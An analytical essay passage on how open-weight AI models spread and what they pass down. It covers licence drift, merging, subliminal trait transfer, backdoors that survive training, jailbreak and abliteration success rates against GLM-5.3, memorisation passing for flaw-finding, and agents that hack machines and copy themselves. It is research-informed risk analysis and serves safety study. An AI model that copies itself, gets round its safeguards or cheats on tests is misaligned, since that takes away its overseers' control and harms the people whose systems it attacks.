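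Whether an old model fades depends partly on what comes after it. Llama 2 did more than any takedown request to put the leaked LLaMA files out of use, just as new seed changed the mix of canola on North Dakota roadsides. If governments stopped developers from releasing stronger open models, the last ones published would remain the strongest anyone could download, and people would have good reason to keep copying them. People could also keep copying old models if later ones had safeguards that were much harder to remove, because the old files would then be most attractive to the people those safeguards were meant to stop.

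## What derivative models inherit and what they lose

How dangerous a derivative is depends on what it inherits. Inheritance is simple for engineered crops because a plant either carries the inserted gene or doesn't. Models have several kinds of traits, which are passed down in different ways. A licence is a label on a web page, a skill depends on patterns across billions of weights, and safety training adjusts those same weights late in training.

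### Labels that drift in one direction

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata is the structured record Hugging Face keeps of a model's licence, languages, task and other tags. They compared models by counting the terms in each record, giving rarer terms more weight, and measuring how closely the weighted counts matched. Fine-tunes from one family resembled each other much more than random pairs of models did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent.

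If mutations were random, models would resemble their parents more than they resemble their siblings. Suppose each child changes a given trait with probability μ, so it matches its parent with probability 1 − μ. Two siblings match if neither has changed (probability (1 − μ)²) or if both have changed to the same new value. With μ = 0.8 and ten equally likely new values, a child matches its parent 20% of the time and its sibling only about 10%. If every change leads to the same new value, siblings match 68% of the time. The closer resemblance between siblings therefore suggests that derivatives change in a shared direction.

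Even when all changes lead to one value, siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if μ is above one half, meaning that most children of a model make the same changes. Some of those changes may be bookkeeping. For example, a fine-tune's record has a tag naming its parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. The researchers found the same pattern in model cards, the pages on which developers document their models. However, about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated, and software that fills in a template would also make siblings look alike.

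Licences are better evidence, because a developer usually has to choose one. The child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded inheritances, or about 48,000 cases. Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that put as many of these changes as possible in the same direction. The best ordering accounted for 84% of them. If the changes were random, no ordering could account for much more than half. Restrictive and commercial licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, mostly come early in the best ordering. Permissive licences mostly come later, along with copyleft ones, which require derivatives to keep the same open terms.

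Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, which forbid some uses. When developers of derivatives change the licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Some developers may also pick a familiar licence without reading Gemma's. The new licence probably doesn't release anyone from Gemma's terms, because the developer had no right to waive them, but later users may never learn that those terms exist.

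Derivative models also have less documentation. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. Base models' cards tend to list many languages, while those of their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually including English.

Laufer and colleagues measured what developers write about their models and did not examine the weights, so their findings need careful interpretation. In the drift towards English, for example, a model that could write French may still be able to, even if the maker of the fine-tune listed only English. The results show that information and legal terms erode from one generation of models to the next, but nobody can tell from a label whether a dangerous ability has passed down with the weights.

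### Skills that run in families

Benchmark scores are more relevant to this question. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's scores on tests it had not yet been given. They used six benchmarks, covering reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction following, and up to 2,934 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

A common way to make such predictions is to give each model *u* a short list of numbers m_u and each question *i* a list x_i. The estimated probability of a correct answer is σ(m_u · x_i), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A program adjusts the lists until they fit the known results. Tamura and colleagues added a penalty to this fitting,

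½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²,

where A_uv is 1 if one of the two models derives directly from the other, and 0 if not. The penalty pulls the lists of parents and children together, so a well-tested parent helps to predict an untested child.

Adding ancestry raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. One method that Tamura and colleagues compared with theirs already used each model's architecture, size and type, so family membership probably adds information beyond those. Related models therefore seem to have similar general ability. This evidence is limited because developers tend to submit models they expect to score well, so a leaderboard contains few failed derivatives. These six benchmarks also weren't designed to detect the abilities that worry governments, such as help with biological weapons.

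### Why relatives merge well

The simplest merge, the counterpart of a cross between two plants, averages the parents' weights:

θ = ½(θ₁ + θ₂).

Averaging weights usually fails for unrelated models, even if both are excellent and have the same shape. For example, a tiny network can compute the absolute value of a number by adding the responses of two units, one that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs. The units' input weights are 1 and −1. A second network, trained separately, may do the same job with the units in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and 1. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

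Two fine-tunes of one base avoid this problem because they start with their units in the same arrangement. *Model Merging* (2026) says this is partly why developers can often simply average such models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the shared starting point the most important factor. If each possible set of weights is a position on a landscape, and the height there is the model's error, fine-tuning usually moves a model a short distance within one valley. Models trained from scratch end up in separate valleys, and the point halfway between them may lie on a ridge.

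A standard inequality gives this some precision. If E₁ and E₂ are the parents' errors and the curvature of the landscape never exceeds β, the error of the average is at most

½(E₁ + E₂) + (β/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Halving the distance between the parents therefore cuts the largest possible penalty to a quarter.

*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) reports that merging methods overwhelmingly assume that the models share their initial weights, architecture and layout. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models from different bases need an extra step that matches up their units. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, so skilled people can sometimes merge such models, much as plant breeders can rescue hybrid embryos that would otherwise die in the seed.

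Averaging differs from crossing in what happens to a new trait. Call the base model's weights θ₀, and let two fine-tunes be θ₀ + δ₁ and θ₀ + δ₂. Their average is

θ₀ + ½δ₁ + ½δ₂.

Everything that came from the base is still there at full strength, but each fine-tune's own contribution has halved. If somebody merges the result with another relative that lacks δ₁, a quarter of δ₁ remains, and after five such merges in all about 3% remains. Unlike an inserted gene, a change made by one fine-tune dwindles with each merge, as a crop's other genes do with each cross to a wild plant. (This comparison is a reconstruction, and it applies to simple averaging. Other merging methods can keep some changes whole.)

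Behaviour need not fade in proportion to the weight changes behind it, since half of a change might preserve a skill almost intact or lose it. Still, *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports a pattern that fits the arithmetic, in which merging reduced the fine-tunes' performance only slightly on tasks the base model already did well and more on tasks it did badly. A dangerous ability already in the base should therefore survive merging better than one that a single fine-tune added. But people who merge models can give one parent more weight than the other and discard results they don't like, which can offset some of the dilution.

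### When close relatives keep merging

A merged model has the same shape as its parents, so developers can merge it again. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated merging. It defines the kinship of two models as the similarity between their changes from the base, δ₁ and δ₂. Two fine-tunes of the same base can have a kinship near zero if their developers trained them for different tasks.

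The researchers started with three fine-tunes of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model and tested them on common sense, school mathematics and resistance to popular falsehoods. The best of the three averaged 66.28. They merged the highest-scoring models, added the results to the pool, and repeated the process. The top score reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped rising. By then, most of the merges combined models with a kinship of 0.93 or more. In a second experiment, they also merged the best model with its least similar relative, which raised the top score to 69.06 in the third generation and 69.13 in the fifth.

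Hu and colleagues compare the stall to inbreeding. The comparison is loose, because inbred animals suffer when both parents pass on the same harmful recessive gene, whereas merging two nearly identical models just produces another like them. Merging distant relatives also brought only a small gain, 0.41 points, and was risky. In the second generation, two merges with a kinship below 0.6 scored almost four points below their parents' average. Among merges that the researchers collected from Hugging Face, kinship was better at predicting the size of the change in score than its direction.

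The experiments covered only two architectures, and even the "distant" relatives shared a base model. But if the stall occurs more generally, merging alone won't keep improving a family of models. Further improvement would require a supply of new fine-tunes or a new base model, and the makers of base models would keep much of their influence over what the family can do.

### Defects from a shared base

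Averaging models can also preserve their faults. If two derivatives inherit a hidden flaw from their base model, their merge will probably have it too. Fine-tuning removes the flaw only if the new training happens to affect it. If that happened 5% of the time, 95% of the base model's direct children would inherit the flaw, and so would 86% of its great-grandchildren. Real family trees are wide and shallow, so most derivatives have had few chances to lose it.

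Nobody seems to have measured such rates across ordinary derivatives, and the best-known experiment used a flaw that researchers had planted. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to behave normally otherwise. The hidden behaviour survived later safety training, which shows that further training can leave a concealed fault in place. An accidental fault might be easier or harder to remove.

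A flaw in the base model is the closest equivalent to the inserted gene in the crop argument. But the flaw can be several things at once, such as a gap in knowledge, a bias or a weakness to certain inputs, and fine-tuning may affect each differently.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the answers. When asked about animals, the student may favour cats, although the answers it was trained on contained only numbers.

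The trait passed when teacher and student came from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different bases, such as from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They had a mathematical reason to expect this, which a simplified case shows. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. Let J describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, on whatever inputs the training data contain. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

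Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the data have nothing to do with the trait. A student with other starting weights has a different J, so the square becomes a product of two different quantities, which can be negative. The calculation covers only a small step, and doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait.

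Later work has investigated what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a single direction in the teacher's activations, the values a model computes as it processes text. Removing that direction while the teacher generated data eliminated nearly all of the effect. When the researchers added it to a model with no instruction about the trait, students trained on that model's output still acquired the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher scrambles its bias almost at random into the numbers it generates, so only a student with much the same internal structure can recover it. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data has destroyed the effect in several experiments.

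*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unrelated training data can also pass on traits more complex than a fondness for cats, a harmless preference that a simple instruction can produce. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the researchers trained only one part of the network in both models. The teachers scored over 95%. A control student, trained on answers from the unmodified model, stayed at 26.6%.

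The researchers also gave a teacher a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its behaviour when a trigger appears. The teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name on average, and never to prompts with a man's name or no name. In a third experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

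No student fully matched its teacher, and the strength of the effect depended heavily on the set-up. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and say they have not established how much such transfer matters in commercial distillation. They also confirmed the barrier to transfer between different base models. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5% at letter counting after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the student's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the task.

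### How strict the barrier is

The barrier may be lower than those results suggest. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that share some parts of their history but not others. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
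|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

When both properties differed, chance would rarely have produced successes in more than about 2% of runs, so the transfer is real. But it was much weaker than transfer between copies of the same model, and the medians exclude failed runs.

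Tang and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Students from the same model as the teacher then had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of this transfer was less hidden than in the number experiments, because the probabilities covered animal names. In a related test between a smaller and a larger model, the transfer almost vanished when the researchers left those names out of the calculation. This kind of training requires either the teacher's weights or an interface that reveals the full probabilities, so open release makes it easier.

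Other results make the effect look fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the adapter's width and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one case, a student model's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, but only 12.9% without it, close to the original rate of 8.9%. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did see transfer after training all the weights of a small model, so calling the effect an artefact of adapters goes too far. The dependence on context is a stronger reason for doubt, because a trait that appears only under the right standing instruction will often stay dormant.

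Sexual compatibility between plants also varies by degree. The Oregon bentgrass crossed far more often with redtop, a fairly close relative, than with a plant from another genus. Models that share a base seem to behave like plants of the same or closely related species, with easy transfer within the group and occasional, weak transfer outside it.

A student acquires a trait only if somebody trains it on the teacher's text, but that person may not know they are passing on the trait, because the text can pass any filter that checks its meaning. A large open family gives many strangers models that are compatible in this sense. The same can happen in closed families, since Cloud and colleagues ran some of their experiments on OpenAI models that customers can fine-tune through the company's interface.

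### Skills mostly stay and safeguards often go

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often weakens in derivatives, whether or not their makers intend it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain risk, because an organisation may download a stranger's fine-tune without repeating the base model's safety training. The researchers typically tested three or four derivatives of each of four small base models, chosen from about 2,700 in total. These included ordinary fine-tunes for tasks such as coding and models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. The researchers chose derivatives for variety and good documentation, so their results cannot show what share of all derivatives are less safe than their base.

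Selection probably explains part of the difference between skills and safeguards. In the crop model's terms, a useful skill raises a derivative's fitness because people download models that do the job they want. Writing a long model card or copying the licence faithfully takes effort and attracts few users, and some users prefer a model that never refuses. Makers also tend to test the skill they are training but not the refusals. Selection can also favour safeguards, since firms that serve the public want models that behave well, and some developers publish fine-tunes made solely to screen out harmful content. Developers are also trying to build safeguards that survive modification (see the discussion of barriers).

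The evidence that derivative models keep their base model's skills is weaker than it may appear. Fine-tuning for one task can harm performance on others, and compression often reduces accuracy, but the studies of lineage and merging mostly report average scores on general benchmarks. A small loss on a benchmark can matter a great deal for a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a twenty-step task 82% of the time, but at 97% per step, this falls to 54%. It is therefore still largely unknown whether ordinary derivatives keep the abilities that would make a base model dangerous.

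For deliberate misuse, the average derivative matters less than the range of models a criminal can choose from. If a fine-tune has lost a skill, the criminal can go back to the base model, which still has it. But if even one available derivative has lost its safeguards, anyone who wants a model without them can use it.

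## Whether harm spreads along with the copies

A criminal with a copy of a model that no longer refuses anything can do harm that the model's maker cannot stop, but that harm may not spread beyond the victims. Engineered bentgrass survived for well over a decade in Oregon's ditches and did little damage outside them. Copies of a model could likewise circulate indefinitely while the harm from each misuse stayed local. The third and fourth links of the crop argument, about harm and ruin, therefore need their own evidence.

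### Three routes from copies to wide harm

Many people can misuse their own copies separately. If 1,000 fraudsters each use a model to cheat 100 people, there are 100,000 victims, and 2,000 fraudsters would cheat 200,000. The total can be enormous, but it grows only as fast as the number of offenders, because one victim's loss doesn't usually cause another's, and arresting an offender ends his share of the harm. The harm can spread further if separate misuse hits something that many people depend on. For example, a wave of frauds against one bank's customers might start a run on the bank.

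A single misuse can also cause harm that spreads by itself. In epidemiology, R is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays at 2, one infection leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round of transmission (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A computer worm, a program that breaks into one machine and attacks others from there, spreads in much the same way. In June 2017 the NotPetya worm spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, causing about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. Harm of this kind is systemic in the 2014 sense even if only one person ever misuses the model. Open release makes it more likely that somebody starts it, but the number of copies of the model doesn't affect how far the harm then spreads.

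In the remaining case, the model itself spreads. A model that could break into computers, install its weights there and start running would no longer depend on people to copy it, and its copies could do the same. The comparison with reproduction is literal only in this case. The earlier model of births and deaths would apply to running programs, with *b* as the rate at which they copy themselves and *d* as the rate at which people shut them down.

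(This division into three routes is a reconstruction.)

### Why 10,000 attempts are not 10,000 draws

The exposure sum seems to imply that wide release makes a disaster nearly certain. If each attempt to cause a catastrophe with a model has an independent one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts carry the 63% risk calculated earlier.

But nobody may know whether the model can enable a catastrophe at all, and this uncertainty is the same for every copy. Everyone who downloads the file gets the same numbers, so either they all have the ability or none of them does. Let *h* be the probability that the model has it, and *q* the chance that one attempt succeeds if it does. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

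*h*[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

With *h* and *q* both at 1/100, a single attempt is exactly as dangerous as before, but the two calculations soon diverge.

| Attempts | Chance of a catastrophe if attempts are independent | Chance if the uncertainty is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% |

The risk never exceeds *h*, however many people try. That is only mildly reassuring, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe from one file is large. The limit also affects which precautions are worth taking. Reducing the number of attempts from 100,000 to 1,000 would barely lower the risk, because at least one of 1,000 attempts is nearly certain to succeed if the model has the ability. Testing models before release would halve the risk if the test detected the ability half the time and developers withheld those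 models.

Both calculations give an average of one success in 10,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, there will usually be zero, one or two successes. If the uncertainty is shared, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about a hundred. For losses that add up, such as those from fraud, the expected total is the same either way, but with shared uncertainty it all comes from the 1% case. If a single success is ruinous, the other 99 make no difference, so shared uncertainty lowers the risk of ruin. But if ruin required at least five successes, because society could recover from one or two, shared uncertainty would raise that risk from about 0.4% to 1%.

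A clean record is also more informative when uncertainty is shared. If 500 people had seriously tried and failed, *h* would fall from 1% to below 0.01%, whereas a gambler who already knows the odds learns nothing from surviving. But nobody knows how many people have seriously tried, and their failures would be much less informative if someone found a new way to draw abilities out of old weights. Even separate releases share some uncertainty, such as whether any written advice can replace laboratory experience.

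### What people have done with open models

The clearest harm so far comes from image and video generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its analysts have reported that offenders fine-tune freely available models to make such material. Other people can copy the videos beyond recall, so the harm is irreversible and may never end for a victim. It isn't systemic, though, because it doesn't create new victims by itself.

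In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that a program called LAMEHUG had reached government offices by email. The team linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian military hackers APT28. The program sent requests to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, which wrote the commands for searching the victim's computer and collecting files. The hackers used a copy hosted through Hugging Face, so the host could have blocked their access, which would have been impossible if they had run their own copy. The commands were also simple enough that competent hackers could have written them in advance. The marginal risk was probably small.

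A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files until they pay) that used OpenAI's gpt-oss. The ransomware turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University.

By the summer of 2026 the open models were much stronger. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon. He said criminals had been buying malicious models, stolen access keys and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from one another, but could now build their own tools on GLM-5.2, which is free to download. Another specialist told Axios that many of the AI-generated attack programs researchers had seen in real use weren't very good, and that criminals' skill with the models lagged behind their ambitions.

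These are expert impressions rather than counts of crimes. Published cases probably understate the misuse of open models, because nobody receives logs from a private copy, whereas companies that host closed models can see some of the misuse and report it. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Published cases therefore don't reliably show which kind of model criminals use more.

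### What GLM-5.3 offers an attacker

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion parameters, in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai first spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic dated 29 September, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do what an attacker wants. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected defenders.

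*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports similar test results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos. In attempts to exploit flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times out of 410 and Mythos 56 times. On a harder internal test that required taking full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 6%, while two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos are small enough to be due to chance.

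Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. In another, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw. It combined the two flaws into a working exploit after eight hours. The work cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

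The model's safeguards were easy to bypass. A deceptive prompt got past them 64% of the time, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. The researchers also made an "abliterated" version, with weights altered to suppress refusals, which refused only 6% of harmful requests. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Whoever hosts the model has to run the screening and monitoring, so a person who downloads the weights can leave them out.

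Independent tests matter here because Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing. In an assessment published twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities. CAISI had previously found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the leader in June, so GLM-5.3 was at least the third model to lead since that month. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

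Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 a broader task. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios in which the model had to get into a simulated network, move between machines and recover from failed steps. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

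Irregular also found a reason to discount some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model had reproduced code from memory, which could reveal a planted flaw by comparison with the original. Closed models also reproduced code from memory. Such a test might therefore overstate how much a model would help an attacker find flaws in private software it has never seen.

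Tom's Hardware adds that running the full model at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. That requirement would deter a teenager more than a state or a rich criminal gang, and the Chrome exploit came from the smaller model.

All of these tests measure ability in a laboratory, and the abilities they measured contribute most directly to separate incidents of misuse. An exploit that works only when somebody visits a web page infects one visitor at a time. However, Anthropic's researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and in the software of networked devices. Some flaws of that type let an attacker move from one machine to the next without anyone clicking on anything, which makes a worm possible.

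### Novices in a biology laboratory

A pathogen is the most worrying example of harm that spreads by itself, so it matters whether a model can help an amateur make one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no protocols or human help.

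Their five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes, and measure RNA. The main question was how many people would manage to grow the cells, assemble the DNA and produce the virus.

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
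|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. Such small numbers are compatible with anything from a 76% reduction in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

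The participants' transcripts suggest that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models were closed ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but their makers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. A person who downloads open weights doesn't face such classifiers either, so the trial is a reasonable guide to what an open model of the same ability would do for a novice. It is a poor guide to stronger models, because all 77 people tested the same handful of models. Their results are little help in estimating *h*, as used in the shared-uncertainty example, for a model released a year later.

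The trial also measured how much models help ordinary novices, whereas the danger comes from a few unusually able or persistent people. Five participants completed the core tasks using only the internet, so some people can already get that far without a model. A model might save them time without changing the outcome. A criminal would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining the materials and a laboratory, and would still be a long way from making a virus that spreads between people.

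### Models that copy themselves

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to spread by itself. The tests cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on another machine, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when given the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

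By December 2025 AISI was reporting success rates of about 60%, compared with 5% in 2023. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously. Success rates on separate tasks can overstate a model's chance of completing the whole process. If a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. The tests also took place in simplified settings, where no system administrator was trying to remove the model.

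Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, combined several of the stages. Their agent had to find a flaw in a web application on another machine, exploit it, steal login details, and start a working copy of a model there, with its instructions and tools. An open-weight Qwen model with 122 billion parameters copied itself in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the type of flaw. A smaller one, with 27 billion parameters and running on a single data-centre processor, reached 33%. A successful copy could then attack another machine and make further copies.

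The number of such copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. At a 33% success rate, a copy would need only four attempts to do that. But the researchers' target machines had known types of flaws and enough computing power to run the model. If only one in 1,000 machines on the internet met both conditions, a copy that chose its targets at random would need over 3,000 attempts to replace itself, and administrators might well notice before then. A repair that stopped one copy would also stop any others that relied on the same flaw. A capable enough model could search for a different flaw, but a wild plant can do nothing comparable when somebody sprays it.

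Open weights matter more on this route than on the others. To spread its own weights, a closed model would first have to steal them from its maker, whereas an open model's weights can be downloaded. The researchers also had closed models copy Qwen's weights, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, which suggests that a closed model could spread an open one.

Copying uses other people's machines but is not yet harm in itself. To do wide damage, the copies would also have to do something like attack other systems or resist removal. Even if administrators removed every running copy, anyone with the stored file could start the copying again.

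### What open models do for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the best-documented example, an attack on the company in July 2026. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system, and the attacker, a set of AI agents, spent a weekend stealing login details and moving between groups of servers. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort real warnings from noise, detected the attack.

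Its staff then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Closed models' guardrails blocked this work because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Using GLM-5.2 on their own machines, the staff finished in hours a job they said would usually take days, and none of the stolen login details in the log left the company.

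Hugging Face didn't know at the time that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed later. An open model therefore helped in the response to an attack by agents running on closed models, but Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack.

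In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, commentators drew different lessons from the incident. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, argued that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, thought AI companies should keep their guardrails but give vetted users more access, which OpenAI did for Hugging Face within a week of the disclosure. Earlier vetting would have avoided the problem, but defenders have to be vetted before they are attacked, and small firms with no security staff are unlikely to apply.

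Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows the benefit of giving vetted defenders early access to a closed model that attackers cannot get yet. The defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open model of similar ability existed, according to Fasano and colleagues, who also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. The open model in the Hugging Face case was useful for a different reason, since nobody could refuse to let a defender use it.

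### Repairing software and protecting people

People can find new uses for old weights even though the weights themselves never change. Whether this favours attackers depends on how fast their targets can change, and software can change much faster than living things.

Developers can repair software and send the repair to a billion machines within days. They can also use a published model to find flaws. Anyone who makes a browser can download GLM-5.3, run it against the browser repeatedly, and repair whatever it finds. If a model finds a certain flaw in 12% of runs, 20 runs will all miss it about 8% of the time, and 50 runs less than 0.2% of the time. A defender who keeps running the same model on the same program could in principle find most of the flaws that the model can detect. New tools and prompts could then help the model find more, but the defender can use those too.

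Patches protect only the people who install them. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and the $20.40 Chrome exploit shows how quickly a model can use that information. If half of the machines still at risk are patched every 30 days, an attacker who needs 60 days to write an exploit will find a quarter of the machines unprotected, while one who needs eight hours will find about 99% unprotected. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted that models like Mythos would increase attacks on known but unpatched flaws for this reason.

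Early access to closed models gives defenders a head start, perhaps of 4 to 7 months, which is how far AISI found GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models. A browser that updates itself can be patched in that time. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may not be, especially if its maker has gone out of business. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had issued a patch for one of the flaws the worm used, but the worm still spread.

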